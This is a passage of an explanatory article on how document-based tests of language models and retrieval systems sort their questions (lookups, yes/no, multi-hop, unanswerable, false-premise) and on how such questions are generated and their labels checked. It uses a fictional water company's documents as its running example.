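# Question types in document-based tests of language models: what yes/no, single-hop, multi-hop and adversarial questions reveal

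## What document-grounded questions test

A document-grounded question is one that a language model should answer from supplied documents, not from what it learned in training. People ask such questions when the facts they need are in a contract, a set of company reports or a patient's file. Developers use them to test whether a model can do this work before anyone relies on it. Most of these tests sort their questions into types: yes/no questions, lookups of one fact, questions that require combining several facts, requests for a summary, and questions that the documents cannot answer. The types matter because a model can fail in several different ways, and any one question can reveal only some of them.

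### Memory and documents

A language model learns facts during training and stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It will probably complete "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest", even without a document. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) called this store parametric memory in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They paired it with a non-parametric memory, a collection of texts that a program can search and people can inspect and update. A closed-book test asks the model questions without giving it any documents, so it tests only parametric memory.

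A model's memory stops growing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what a model was never trained on. It adds that a model answering from memory cannot point to the passage that supports its answer.

A model that summarises a supplied document well may struggle to answer factual questions from memory, and vice versa. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, therefore measures the two skills separately. In its document test, each prompt includes an instruction to answer only from the supplied text.

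Whether a response is correct depends on which sources the instructions allow. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) lets models use memory as well as documents, so a model should decline to answer only when the fact is in neither. Under a documents-only rule, it should decline whenever the documents lack the fact, even if the fact is in its memory. A test's prompt therefore has to make clear which rule applies.

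A model given a document in its prompt may still answer from memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The model could answer from that statement or from the fact stored in its weights. Rewording the question sometimes changed which one it used, and the paper concludes that preference for memory or text is not a stable property of a model.

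### The whole document or a search

Testers either place the full text of the documents in the prompt, ahead of the question, or use a search to find the relevant parts. With the full text, the evidence is certain to be there, so a wrong answer suggests the model misread or misused it. But prompts have a maximum length, and long ones take more computing power to process and include a lot of irrelevant text. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) recommends full text where the evidence is spread evenly over several documents, and a search where the relevant facts are sparse, assuming the search finds them.

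The search-based set-up is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A system searches a document collection for passages, and a language model then answers from them. A passage, which many papers call a chunk, is a piece of a document, often a few hundred words long. RAG can handle archives far too large for any prompt, but the model receives only fragments. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* that a passage usually loses its document's date, author and section headings, and that the model is not shown where in the document the passage appeared.

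In the simplest RAG systems, the designer fixes the order of the steps. In the newer "agentic" systems that Tang and colleagues review, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. This helps with questions for which no one can plan the searches in advance, but it also lets the model stop too early.

### One query from question to answer

A small example will serve here and in later sections. A fictional water company has three documents:

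- The 2024 report gives leakage, the share of water lost from the pipes, as 18%.
- The 2025 report gives leakage as 15% and names Tom Vale as head of operations.
- A staff notice places Vale at the Eastgate depot.

Nothing else in the documents is relevant to leakage, Vale or his post. A user might ask at which depot the 2025 head of operations is based.

A retrieval-augmented generation system does part of its work before it receives a question. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) call this part the index process in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. A program cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors alongside the text.

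The system also turns the question into a vector and compares it with the stored ones, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them. It keeps the closest few passages, perhaps five or ten. Many systems also run a keyword search, which is often more reliable for proper names and identifiers. A second model, the reranker, may then reorder the results and drop the least relevant. The system puts the remaining passages into a prompt with the question, and the language model writes the answer.

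For the depot question, the search has to return two passages. The 2025 report is much easier to find than the staff notice because it shares the phrase "head of operations" with the question. The staff notice contains Vale's name, but the question doesn't, so in an archive with hundreds of staff notices, the right one could easily rank below notices about other people at other depots. An agentic system can get around this by reading Vale's name in the report and searching again with it.

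A hop is one step of finding a fact that the answer depends on. The depot question takes two hops, one from the post to the name and one from the name to the depot. Researchers count hops differently. The survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) calls the notion ambiguous, since a hop may lead to another document or to another section of the same one, whereas *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts one hop per distinct document. The depot question has two hops by either count.

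Gold evidence is the passages that the test's makers marked as containing the information needed to answer the question. Here, those passages are the line naming Vale in the 2025 report and the line placing him at Eastgate. In *Know Your RAG*, Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a typical test item as a triplet of context, question and answer, where the context is the passage the search should find.

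### Where the query can fail

A system can fail to answer a question because its search misses the passage that contains the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a RAG system of the sort companies use and sorted its errors into 16 types. One question asked about the financing of two companies, but every top-ranked passage dealt with only one of them. Another asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and the search classed the passage with the answer as irrelevant because it referred to "the country" rather than naming the Philippines. Sometimes the search finds the right passage, but the reranker then discards it.

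**A model can misread the documents in its prompt.** Given annual reports for 2024 and 2025, it might give the 2024 figure when asked for the 2025 one. Leung and colleagues report a case in which a model was asked about the sentences of two defendants and gave one defendant's prison term and the other's right to appeal.

**The model combines facts wrongly.** It may find the figures 18% and 15% but subtract them incorrectly, or put two dates in the wrong order. In one of Leung's cases, the model was asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. It added two figures that did not belong together and reported a reduction of $50 million instead of $30 million. It still named the right company, so a test that graded only the name would have missed the error.

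**Memory overrides the text.** If the water company were real, a model might have learned an old leakage figure in training and repeat it even when given the new report. A model can also use general knowledge to fill a gap in the documents. In another of Leung's cases, the model was asked for a company's total liabilities, which the documents did not give. It put together a plausible accounting sum and answered $85 million.

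**The model answers when it should abstain.** *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as refusing to answer, and includes partial cases in which a model says it does not know and then guesses. In a documents-only test, abstention has the narrower meaning of declining to answer because the documents do not support an answer. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a question about copper horse armour, an item added to the video game Minecraft after the date of their document collection. One model correctly abstained, replying that the passages listed only other kinds of armour. Another said that no such item existed. A third, working without documents, made up a number. The denial is as unsupported as the made-up number, because an item missing from old documents may still exist.

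These failures overlap, and an early one often causes a later one. When the search misses the staff notice, the model may invent a depot or decline to name one. Either way, the user doesn't get the answer, and the response alone doesn't show whether the search or the model failed. Tang and colleagues write that scoring only final answers confuses evidence the system never retrieved with evidence it retrieved and ignored.

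Testers can separate search problems from reading or reasoning problems by asking the same question closed-book, with the passages that the search returned, and with the gold evidence. A model that fails with the retrieved passages but succeeds with the gold evidence probably has a search problem. One that also fails with the gold evidence has trouble reading or reasoning. A closed-book success suggests memory or a lucky guess, though memory is ruled out if the question is about a fictional company. A model may also answer correctly without using the gold evidence it was given, so a stricter test removes or contradicts the evidence and checks whether the answer changes. Banerjee and colleagues instead make the model cite the lines behind its answer, then score the answer and the citation together.

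### Seven questions about three documents

The published schemes divide questions up in various ways, but seven types are enough to show what each can catch.

| Type | Question | Right response | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What was leakage in 2025? | 15% | Missed passage; figure from the wrong year; remembered figure |
| Yes/no | Was it below 16%? | Yes | Same as the lookup, unless a guess hides it |
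| Chained | At which depot is the 2025 head of operations based? | Eastgate | Second passage missed; wrong person followed |
| Synthesis | By how many points did leakage fall? | 3 | One figure missed; wrong arithmetic |
| Summary | What changed between the reports? | Leakage fell from 18% to 15%; the 2025 report names Vale as head of operations | Omission; invented change |
| Unanswerable | What was leakage in 2023? | The documents do not give it | Failure to abstain |
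| False premise | Why did leakage rise in 2025? | It did not rise; it fell from 18% to 15% | Acceptance of the error; invented cause |

The lookup and the yes/no question rest on the same line of the 2025 report, but the yes/no question is less informative. It does catch a model that reads the wrong report, which will answer "no" because the 16% threshold lies between the two years' figures. But a model that has found nothing can still guess "yes" and get the point. Cheng and colleagues excluded yes/no answers from their memory test because a model can guess them.

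The chained and synthesis questions are both multi-hop, since each needs facts from two passages. Searching for "leakage" finds both figures directly, in either order, but nothing in the depot question leads directly to the staff notice. The summary request provides even fewer useful search terms, because it mentions neither leakage nor Vale. It may also lead the model to overstate when Vale took up the post. The 2025 report names him and the 2024 report names nobody, but this does not establish that he started between the two reports.

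Asked about 2023, a model could extend the trend backwards and answer 21%, or claim that the company published no figure that year. The documents support neither answer. A good reply to the false-premise question corrects the assumption rather than abstaining, because the two reports together show that it is wrong. A model that accepts the assumption can easily invent an explanation from general knowledge, such as a cold winter or ageing pipes.

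Suppose two systems take this test. The first searches poorly, so it misses the staff notice and retrieves too little for the summary, but it gets the other five questions right. The second finds and combines all the relevant information but never declines to answer or corrects a user, so it invents a leakage figure for 2023 and a reason for a rise that never took place. Both score five out of seven, or 71%. Better search would help the first system but not the second, whose errors are more dangerous because a user cannot spot them without opening the reports.

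A category profile, which lists scores by question type, would show the difference. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed *CRAG*, a RAG test with eight question types, partly to provide this breakdown, and it scores a missing answer higher than a wrong one. An average depends on the tester's choice of questions as well as on the systems. If the test had ten more lookups and both systems answered them all correctly, each system's score would rise to 15 out of 17, or 88%, without either system improving.

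## Choosing the question categories

The labels in a list of question types often describe different properties. "Yes/no" describes the form of an answer, "multi-hop" describes how many facts the answer depends on, and "unanswerable" describes a gap in the documents. If testers treat these labels as mutually exclusive, scores by category become hard to interpret, because two categories may differ in several ways at once.

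### Five dimensions of a question

Published category lists mix at least five dimensions:

- Answer format is the form of a correct response: yes or no, a short span of text, a list, or prose.
- Reasoning demand is what the model must do with the facts once it has them, such as comparing them or following a chain.
- Number of sources is how many passages the gold evidence occupies.
- Answerability is whether the documents support an answer, and whether the question's own assumptions are true.
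- Wording distance is how far the question's terms differ from the document's.

Every question has a value on each dimension, as these examples about the water company show:

| Question | Format | Reasoning | Sources | Answerable | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was leakage below 16% in 2025? | Yes/no | Check against a threshold | 1 | Yes | Close |
| Is the 2025 head of operations based at Eastgate? | Yes/no | Chain | 2 | Yes | Close |
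| Did a smaller share of the water escape in 2025 than in 2024? | Yes/no | Comparison | 2 | Yes | Distant |
| Was leakage above 20% in 2023? | Yes/no | None possible | 0 | No | Close |
| By how many points did leakage fall? | Number | Subtraction | 2 | Yes | Close |

The Eastgate question is both a yes/no question and a multi-hop question. Such questions are common in published tests. *MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024), a set of 2,556 questions about news articles, includes one about whether *Fortune* links past interest rate rises to past conditions while *The Sydney Morning Herald* says future decisions will depend on new data. The answer is "yes", and a model needs both articles to establish it.

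In that dataset, answer format varies with question type. Comparison questions usually have yes/no answers, as do many questions about the order of events. The answer to an inference question is always a name. If a model does better on comparison than on inference, the category scores alone cannot show whether it is better at comparing or is guessing "yes" and "no" successfully.

Some test makers choose each property of a question separately. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *LiveRAG*, built 895 questions by drawing one category at random from each of eight lists, so that no property depends on another. The lists cover wording, spelling mistakes and the user's expertise as well as answer type. Categories within a list can still overlap. The answer-type list has yes/no and comparison as separate options, but one of its example comparison questions asks whether two Chinese cities are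 in the same province, which is also a yes/no question.

*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) allows a question to belong to several types. Many of its 3,099 questions about reports, slides and manuals are both lookups and requests for a list. It defines a "boolean" question as a yes/no question that needs several steps of reasoning, such as whether a bank carried out more than half of a planned share repurchase. Scores on its boolean questions are therefore not comparable with scores from a test whose yes/no questions are simple lookups.

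Most lists of question categories leave out how closely a question's wording matches the document's, even though this can matter as much as the question's type. Loison and colleagues had some question writers work from the page itself and others from only a summary, which made it harder for the second group to reuse the page's phrasing. They scored search results from 0 to 1 by how high the relevant pages ranked. For multi-hop questions, the best search model scored 0.69 when the writer had seen the page and 0.38 when the writer had seen only a summary. Both sets of questions are labeled "multi-hop", though they may differ in more than wording.

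Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025), in *GRADE*, measured wording distance directly and crossed it with the number of hops. They generated questions that needed two to five hops through news articles, and defined the difficulty of the search as

D(q) = 1 − min s(q, c),

where s(q, c) is the similarity between the vectors of question q and a required passage c. Taking the minimum means that the hardest passage to find sets the score, since one missing link breaks the chain. They then sorted the questions into a grid with four hop counts and four levels of D. On sports news, OpenAI's o1-mini got 24% of the questions wrong in the easiest cell and 57% in the hardest. A single "multi-hop" category would have averaged these together.

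### Published schemes compared

Teixeira de Lima and colleagues use only four labels in *Know Your RAG*, but they apply each one to a question together with its passage, so the same question can have different labels in different collections. "By how many points did leakage fall?" needs a subtraction in the water company's documents, but would be a lookup if the 2025 report stated the fall. The paper separates single-fact questions from summary questions by whether an answer could be partly right. "What devices use a USB cable?" is a summary question because naming only some of the devices is correct but incomplete.

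*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by the skill they require. One category, "logic", covers differences in wording, such as when a user asks whether wireless earphones are allowed in a room and the rules ban "electronic devices". Of the 54 answerable questions, 42 combine two categories and count towards both. Combining categories is realistic, but a single error then lowers two scores. The integration category has only 12 questions, so each one is worth about 8 percentage points.

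*EvalQAG* (Soni, Rupapara and colleagues) presents REPolicyQA, a set of 159,069 generated questions about US renewable energy policies. REPolicyQA splits yes/no questions into plain and conditional ones. For example, a household that asks whether it qualifies for a rebate may need the answer "yes, if you install the equipment before the deadline", because "yes" alone could mislead it.

| Scheme | Categories | Dimensions in the list |
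|---|---|---|
| *Know Your RAG* | Single fact; summary; reasoning; unanswerable | Reasoning and answerability; answer format and number of sources have no label |
| *MultiHop-RAG* | Inference (816); comparison (856); temporal (583); null, meaning unanswerable (301) | Reasoning and answerability; format varies with type |
| *CRAG* | Eight types, defined below | Reasoning, format and false premises; no yes/no or unanswerable type |
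| *LIT-RAGBench* | Integration; reasoning; logic; table; abstention | Sources, reasoning, wording and answerability, plus the layout of the evidence |
| REPolicyQA | Yes/no (35,096); conditional yes/no (32,410); factual (28,780); legal obligation (37,331); descriptive (25,452) | Mainly format, plus one subject-matter category |

"Reasoning" has a different meaning in almost every row. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues illustrate it with a yes/no question, based on one passage, about whether a company's electricity use rose over five years. In *LIT-RAGBench*, reasoning means multi-hop questions and numerical calculation, so the "reasoning" scores from the two are for different tasks.

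Yang and colleagues divided *CRAG*'s 4,409 questions more finely:

| Type | Definition | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Asks for a fact that is unlikely to change, such as a birth date | 1,205 | 27% |
| Simple with condition | Asks for a fact under a stated condition, such as a share price on a given date | 689 | 16% |
| Set | Expects several items, such as the continents in the southern hemisphere | 403 | 9% |
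| Comparison | Compares two entities, such as which of two singers started performing first | 536 | 12% |
| Aggregation | Combines search results, for example to count an actor's Oscars | 489 | 11% |
| Multi-hop | Chains facts, such as finding a director's latest film and then its cast | 382 | 9% |
| Post-processing-heavy | Needs further reasoning or processing, such as working out how many days a judge served | 180 | 4% |
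| False premise | Assumes something untrue, such as a rap album that a singer never made | 525 | 12% |

These types overlap too. A question comparing two singers' first performances requires a fact about each singer, so by most definitions it is also a multi-hop question. *CRAG* has no unanswerable type, but Yang and colleagues estimate that the web pages supplied with the test lack the facts needed to answer about 15% of its questions. Answerability therefore varies within every category but is not labelled.

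Subject matter also varies between categories. More than 80% of *CRAG*'s simple questions are about finance or films and only 2% are about sport, while 30% of its false-premise questions are about sport. A gap in accuracy between the two types could therefore partly reflect how much a model knows about sport. Accuracy estimates for small categories are also imprecise. With 180 post-processing questions and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points.

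Many of the multi-hop categories come from HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. It split them into "bridge" questions, which follow a chain through a shared entity, and comparison questions. Lee and colleagues trace the line from HotpotQA to 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020), which has four types, and MuSiQue (2022), which joins single-hop questions into chains of two to four hops. The seven types in *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) include HotpotQA's two, along with numerical and inference questions. Soni and colleagues name ConditionalQA, a 2021 dataset about UK government policies, as a forerunner of their own. Unanswerable questions became a standard part of reading tests with SQuAD 2.0 in 2018.

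### HieraRAG and the number of categories

None of these schemes shows how finely a tester should divide a dimension. Too few categories can hide a weakness, while too many take more work to write and may not differ usefully. Fensore, Dhole and colleagues studied this question in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (June 2026), using a framework they call HieraRAG.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 5,872 questions from a large collection of web pages. The main questions varied in complexity, answer type and wording. Each of these dimensions had a coarse version with two categories. Splitting each category in two produced a medium version with four, and splitting those produced a fine version with eight. For complexity, the coarse version distinguished simple from complex questions, and the fine one included categories such as "entity extraction" and "single-hop inference".

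One RAG system answered all the questions. It used BM25, a keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and passed the top ten to Falcon-3-10B, a small open model. Each answer's score was the cosine similarity between its vector embedding and that of the reference answer.

They judge a division by its discriminative power, which is the standard deviation of the categories' average scores. This is zero if the system does equally well in every category, and high if it does well in some and badly in others.

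| Dimension | 2 categories | 4 categories | 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Answer type | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Wording | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

Each finer division of questions by complexity revealed more variation, while the variation by answer type and by wording peaked at four categories. Complexity would have seemed hardly to matter in a test that only separated simple from complex questions, but with eight categories it had the widest spread of the three.

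Unexpectedly, however, questions that asked for a comparison of concepts had the highest average among the complexity categories, at 0.77, and questions answered by a short span of text had the lowest, at 0.62. The system is unlikely to have been better at synthesis than at lookups. Cosine similarity probably explains much of the difference, because a long answer on the right topic resembles the reference even if a detail is wrong, while a correct sentence containing "15%" may not closely resemble a reference that consists only of "15%". Some of the spread may therefore come from answer length.

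Fensore and colleagues also tested how wording and complexity combine. They generated 1,000 questions in a two-by-two design, with wording either similar to the document's or distant from it, and with questions either simple or complex:

| Wording | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.637 | 0.672 |
| Distant | 0.578 | 0.578 |

Changing the wording from similar to distant lowered the average score by 0.077, while complexity made a difference of only about 0.018. Wording mattered more because it affected how well the search found the source document. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how high that document ranked, questions with similar wording averaged 0.56 and those with distant wording 0.20. A question's complexity makes little difference when the search has already missed the document.

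Complexity raised the score by 0.035 when the wording was similar and not at all when it was distant. These figures fit poorly with the researchers' description of the two effects as additive, meaning that each works independently of the other. Lee and colleagues found that errors generally rose with both hop count and distance. They used vector search, which handles paraphrase better than keyword search, and had a language model judge whether the answers were correct.

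Fensore and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations from one set-up and warn that BM25 probably exaggerates the effect of wording. A stronger search method and a current model could change which dimension matters most. In the main experiments, they controlled only one dimension at a time, so a batch of complex questions might happen to have more distant wording than a batch of simple ones.

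Chance also affects the comparison between two, four and eight categories. Each of the eight complexity categories had about 56 questions, compared with about 167 in each of the two coarse categories, and averages from smaller groups vary more. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, eight equally difficult categories would show a spread of roughly 0.027 by chance. That is about half the spread for complexity and most of the spread for wording.

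A more basic limit is that discriminative power describes one system. Suppose two models both score 90% on lookups and 50% on chained questions. The spread across categories is wide, but it gives no reason to prefer either model. Carmel and colleagues estimate a different quantity, also called discrimination, from the results of many systems. In their model, the probability that a system with skill θ answers a question correctly is

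p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. With a high a, the probability rises steeply around b, so the question separates systems of nearly equal skill. This is closer to what someone choosing between models needs.

People also had trouble recognising the fine categories. Two annotators checked the category labels of 60 questions and agreed only 28.6% of the time, even though two different fine categories with the same parent counted as agreement. The eight categories form four pairs, so a random guess would land in the right pair one time in four, and the annotators may have done little better than chance. The paper instead compares their agreement with a chance rate of 12.5%, or one in eight.

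Fensore and colleagues propose a statistic, the coherence ratio, to detect poor splits without human labels:

ρ = σ / (δ + 0.001).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the average scores of the categories a split creates, and δ is the gap between their combined average and the parent category's average. They treat a ratio above 2 as a clean split and one below 1 as a poor one. Complexity averaged 0.40, so its eight categories had different scores but did not divide their parents cleanly. Answer type averaged 1.44, between the two thresholds. The ratio correlated only weakly with human agreement (0.24, not statistically significant), so it cannot yet replace asking people to apply the labels.

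### A procedure for choosing categories

A tester should start with the decisions that the results must inform, and can leave out any category that could not change one of them. The water company might want to know whether to replace its keyword search, and whether its assistant can answer customers without staff checking its answers. To decide about the search, it needs questions that vary in how closely they match the documents' wording and in how many sources they require. To decide about the assistant, it needs unanswerable and false-premise questions, because an invented answer could reach a customer.

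Which system looks best can depend on the category of question. *HAWKBENCH* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies questions by whether they state outright what to look for and whether they ask for a fact or an explanation. It compares several RAG methods using the same language model. On explicit questions about facts, a method that rewrites the query into smaller ones scored 73.6 out of 100, against 50.2 for one that first builds a memory of the whole collection. On implicit questions that needed an explanation, the rewriting method scored 17.4 and the memory method 35.0. A team's best choice between them therefore depends on which kind of question its users ask.

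The next step is to label every question on each of the five dimensions, then cross only the two or three that are relevant to the decisions. Crossing all five is impractical because five dimensions with three values each make 243 combinations, which would require 12,150 questions at 50 per combination. For the search decision, the company could write equal numbers of one-source and two-source questions, each with close and distant wording. It should spread the other properties evenly across these four groups or keep them fixed.

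Before writing the full set, the tester should check a trial batch for properties that occur together. Loison and colleagues found that tables were 2.2 times as common in the evidence for numerical questions as in the evidence overall, so a low score on tables could have reflected the type of question. They fitted a model that added a separate effect for each property. Most of its predictions came within 5 percentage points of the actual scores, which suggests that the two effects were largely independent. With a small test, balancing the questions from the start is easier than fitting such a model.

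Two people should then label the same sample using only the written definitions, without seeing the intended categories. If they keep confusing two categories, the tester should write a sharper rule or merge them. Four broad labels can work. Annotators in *Know Your RAG* reached kappa values of 0.62 to 0.69 against the majority of their colleagues, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The calculation leaves out questions without a majority, so agreement across all questions was probably lower.

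Similar scores are a weaker reason to merge two categories. One model may score 60% on both unanswerable and false-premise questions, but another may do well on only one of them, and a merged category would hide that difference.

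## Writing the questions and checking their labels

After choosing their categories, testers need questions for each one and a way to check that the questions fit their labels. People and language models both make mistakes when writing questions, and a mislabelled question counts towards the wrong category's score.

### Four sources of questions

Testers can collect questions from users, ask experts to write them, fill in templates with facts from a knowledge graph, or have a language model generate them. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a link marked "based at" from "Tom Vale" to "Eastgate".

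| Source | Realism | Cost | Control over question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| User logs | High, if future users resemble past ones | Experts must still supply the answers | Little; some types may hardly occur |
| Expert authors | Fairly high, though authors know what the document contains | High | Good, with written instructions |
| Templates | Low; the wording is often stilted | Building the graph is the main expense | Very high |
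| Language model | Depends on the prompt | Low, apart from checking | Good, but the model may not follow the instructions |

*Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test as a large set of real questions from a log, with answers from experts. A system that has not launched has no log, and even an established system's log may contain too few questions of an important type. The water company's customers might rarely ask questions with a false premise, for example, but the company would need dozens of them to measure how its assistant responds.

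Even experts can write vague questions. Filice and colleagues quote several from COVID-QA, a set that specialists wrote from research papers. One of them, "What can respiratory viruses cause?", has many correct answers. Templates avoid this problem. For example, "At which depot is the [year] head of [department] based?" always takes two hops, and the graph supplies the answer. But any error in the graph produces a faulty question or a wrong answer.

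A language model that receives the same prompt for every document tends to write long, detailed questions that few users would ask. Filice and colleagues built DataMorgana, the tool behind *LiveRAG*, to prevent this. The tester describes categories in plain language and sets the share of questions for each. For each question, the program randomly draws a document and categories and gives them to a model.

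To imitate COVID-QA, DataMorgana was set to write a mix of factual and open-ended questions of under ten words, as if from a clinical researcher. One of them, "When do RSV infections peak in children?", could pass for an expert's question. However, questions controlled this way scored lower for being answerable from their documents, since a randomly drawn category will sometimes suit the document badly. On the same research papers, they scored 0.89, against 0.98 for questions from a single repeated prompt. On a government agency's documents for citizens, the scores were 0.82 and 0.96. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote and graded these questions, so human graders might have found more faults.

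*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) relies more on filtering. Several language models each receive a passage and a summary of the whole document, then write questions and answers with supporting quotations from the passage. A program compares the quotations with the passage and drops any item whose average match is 0.85 or lower, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It then groups near-duplicate questions, keeps one from each group, and weights it in proportion to the group's size.

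The quotation filter checks that the quoted words are in the passage, but not that they support the answer. Twenty annotators therefore checked about 2,000 questions and judged roughly 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the most reliable questions, with 96% of them valid, but they covered a narrow range. Qwen2.5 32B's questions covered a much wider range but were valid somewhat less often, which is a reason to use several generators.

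Shashidhar and colleagues also collected documents published after 1 March 2025, so that the models they tested could not have memorised them. This protection is temporary, because newer models may have trained on those documents.

### TRIAD's pipeline

A quotation filter cannot establish that a multi-hop question needs more than one passage. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, check this directly. Their program works from the database that a RAG system already uses:

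1. It picks a starting passage, searches for similar ones, and asks a language model to find a topic or name that they share. If there is none, it tries other passages.
2. A model writes a question and a short answer from those passages. The tester sets the type: "composition", which is a chained question, or "comparison" or "intersection", which are synthesis questions. Each type also has a yes/no version.
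3. A second model judges whether the answer is correct, whether the passages support it, and whether the question is clear to someone who has not seen them.
4. The same model looks at each passage alone. If any one of them is enough to answer the question, the program rejects it. The first model can then rewrite a rejected question, but a second rejection is final.
5. The program searches for more passages that resemble the gold evidence, and a third model labels each one relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant ones serve as distractors. To simulate an unanswerable question, the program supplies only distractors.

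The depot question from the water company's documents would pass step 4, because the 2025 report does not give the depot and the staff notice does not give Vale's post. "At which depot is Tom Vale based?" would fail, because the staff notice alone answers it. However, step 1 might never pair these two documents, because the two annual reports resemble each other much more closely than either resembles a staff notice. Chained questions whose passages have little in common are therefore probably rare in a TRIAD set.

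Brehme and Jatowt ran the program on the Wikipedia passages behind HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and checked 100 accepted questions from each by hand. The reference answer was correct for 92% of the HotpotQA sample and 98% of the MuSiQue sample. Several passages were needed to answer 91% of the HotpotQA questions and 85% of the MuSiQue questions, so the automatic check in step 4 had wrongly accepted the other 9% and 15%.

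Errors on this scale can noticeably change a category score. Suppose a model answers 95% of single-hop questions correctly and 60% of real multi-hop questions. If 15% of the questions labeled multi-hop are actually single-hop, the model will score about 65% on that category.

The judge also missed a different kind of error in one published example, a question about whether there is "an actress mentioned" who played two particular roles. The word "mentioned" makes sense only to someone looking at the passages, and the judge's instructions rule out questions that depend on unseen text. The models that wrote, judged and labelled the questions all came from Google's Gemini family, so they may miss the same errors.

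The judge also rejected some good questions. In a sample of 40 rejections, the rejection was correct for 90% of the MuSiQue questions and 85% of the HotpotQA questions. Wrongly rejecting good questions means the tester has to generate more, but it does not distort the scores, so a strict judge is better than a lenient one.

Human-written datasets can have worse labels. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that only 27 of 100 HotpotQA "bridge" questions needed multi-hop reasoning, though it also counted a question as single-hop if its distractors were too weak to mislead anyone.

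### Do generated questions rank systems correctly?

A generated test can be easier or harder than a human-made one and still be useful, provided it ranks systems in the same order. Brehme and Jatowt compared seven RAG set-ups on both kinds of question. The baseline used an embedding model called BGE, five retrieved passages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write the answers. Each of the others changed one component. Recall is the share of the gold evidence that the search found, and correctness is a score from a language model acting as judge. These are the results for MuSiQue:

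| Set-up | Recall, generated | Recall, human-made | Correctness, generated | Correctness, human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.931 | 0.541 | 0.449 | 0.269 |
| Three passages | 0.899 | 0.483 | 0.439 | 0.256 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.247 | 0.105 | 0.242 | 0.200 |
| Google Embedding-001 | 0.946 | 0.629 | 0.459 | 0.299 |
| Google Embedding-002 | 0.967 | 0.772 | 0.440 | 0.323 |
| Gemma 4 31B writes the answers | 0.931 | 0.541 | 0.406 | 0.259 |
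| GPT-5 nano writes the answers | 0.931 | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.374 |

The set-ups rank in broadly the same order in both correctness columns. The rank correlation is 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the same calculation for HotpotQA gives 0.96. MiniLM is far behind on recall and last on correctness for both kinds of question.

But the human-made and generated questions lead to different conclusions about whether to replace BGE with Google's Embedding-002. On the human-made questions, the change raised correctness from 0.269 to 0.323. On the generated ones, the score fell slightly, so a company that relied on them would have kept the weaker search.

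The evidence for the generated questions was probably too easy to find. The baseline already found 93% of the gold evidence, so a better search could find little more. Brehme and Jatowt suggest this is likely because the program chooses passages that resemble one another, which makes them easier for a similarity search to find together.

The generated set also failed to reveal a difference between the language models that appeared on the human-made MuSiQue questions. On MuSiQue, faithfulness, which measures how well the retrieved passages support an answer, was 0.771 for Gemini, 0.700 for GPT-5 nano and 0.571 for Gemma. On the generated questions, all three scored between 0.883 and 0.886. A generated test like this one can identify a bad component, but it is less reliable for choosing between good ones.

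Shashidhar and colleagues tested YourBench by imitating seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They generated new questions from a few Wikipedia pages per subject, for less than $15 in total. The models' average scores ranked them in the same order on the new exam as on the original, a rank correlation of 1.00. The researchers calculated this figure from seven averages, although the paper refers to eight models.

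Across the 56 model-subject pairs, the correlation was only 0.30. The new exam may still have ranked the models correctly within each subject. If its anatomy questions were unusually hard and its astronomy questions unusually easy, the correlation would fall even if the order of the models stayed the same in both subjects. But the perfect match between averages does not show that a generated test produces an accurate profile of scores by category.

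### LoCoMo's category names

Labels can also go wrong after publication, when other researchers reuse a dataset. Adyasha Maharana and colleagues released LoCoMo in 2024, with 1,986 questions about ten conversations that average 588 turns each. Developers often use it to compare memory systems, which store past conversations so a chatbot can look things up later.

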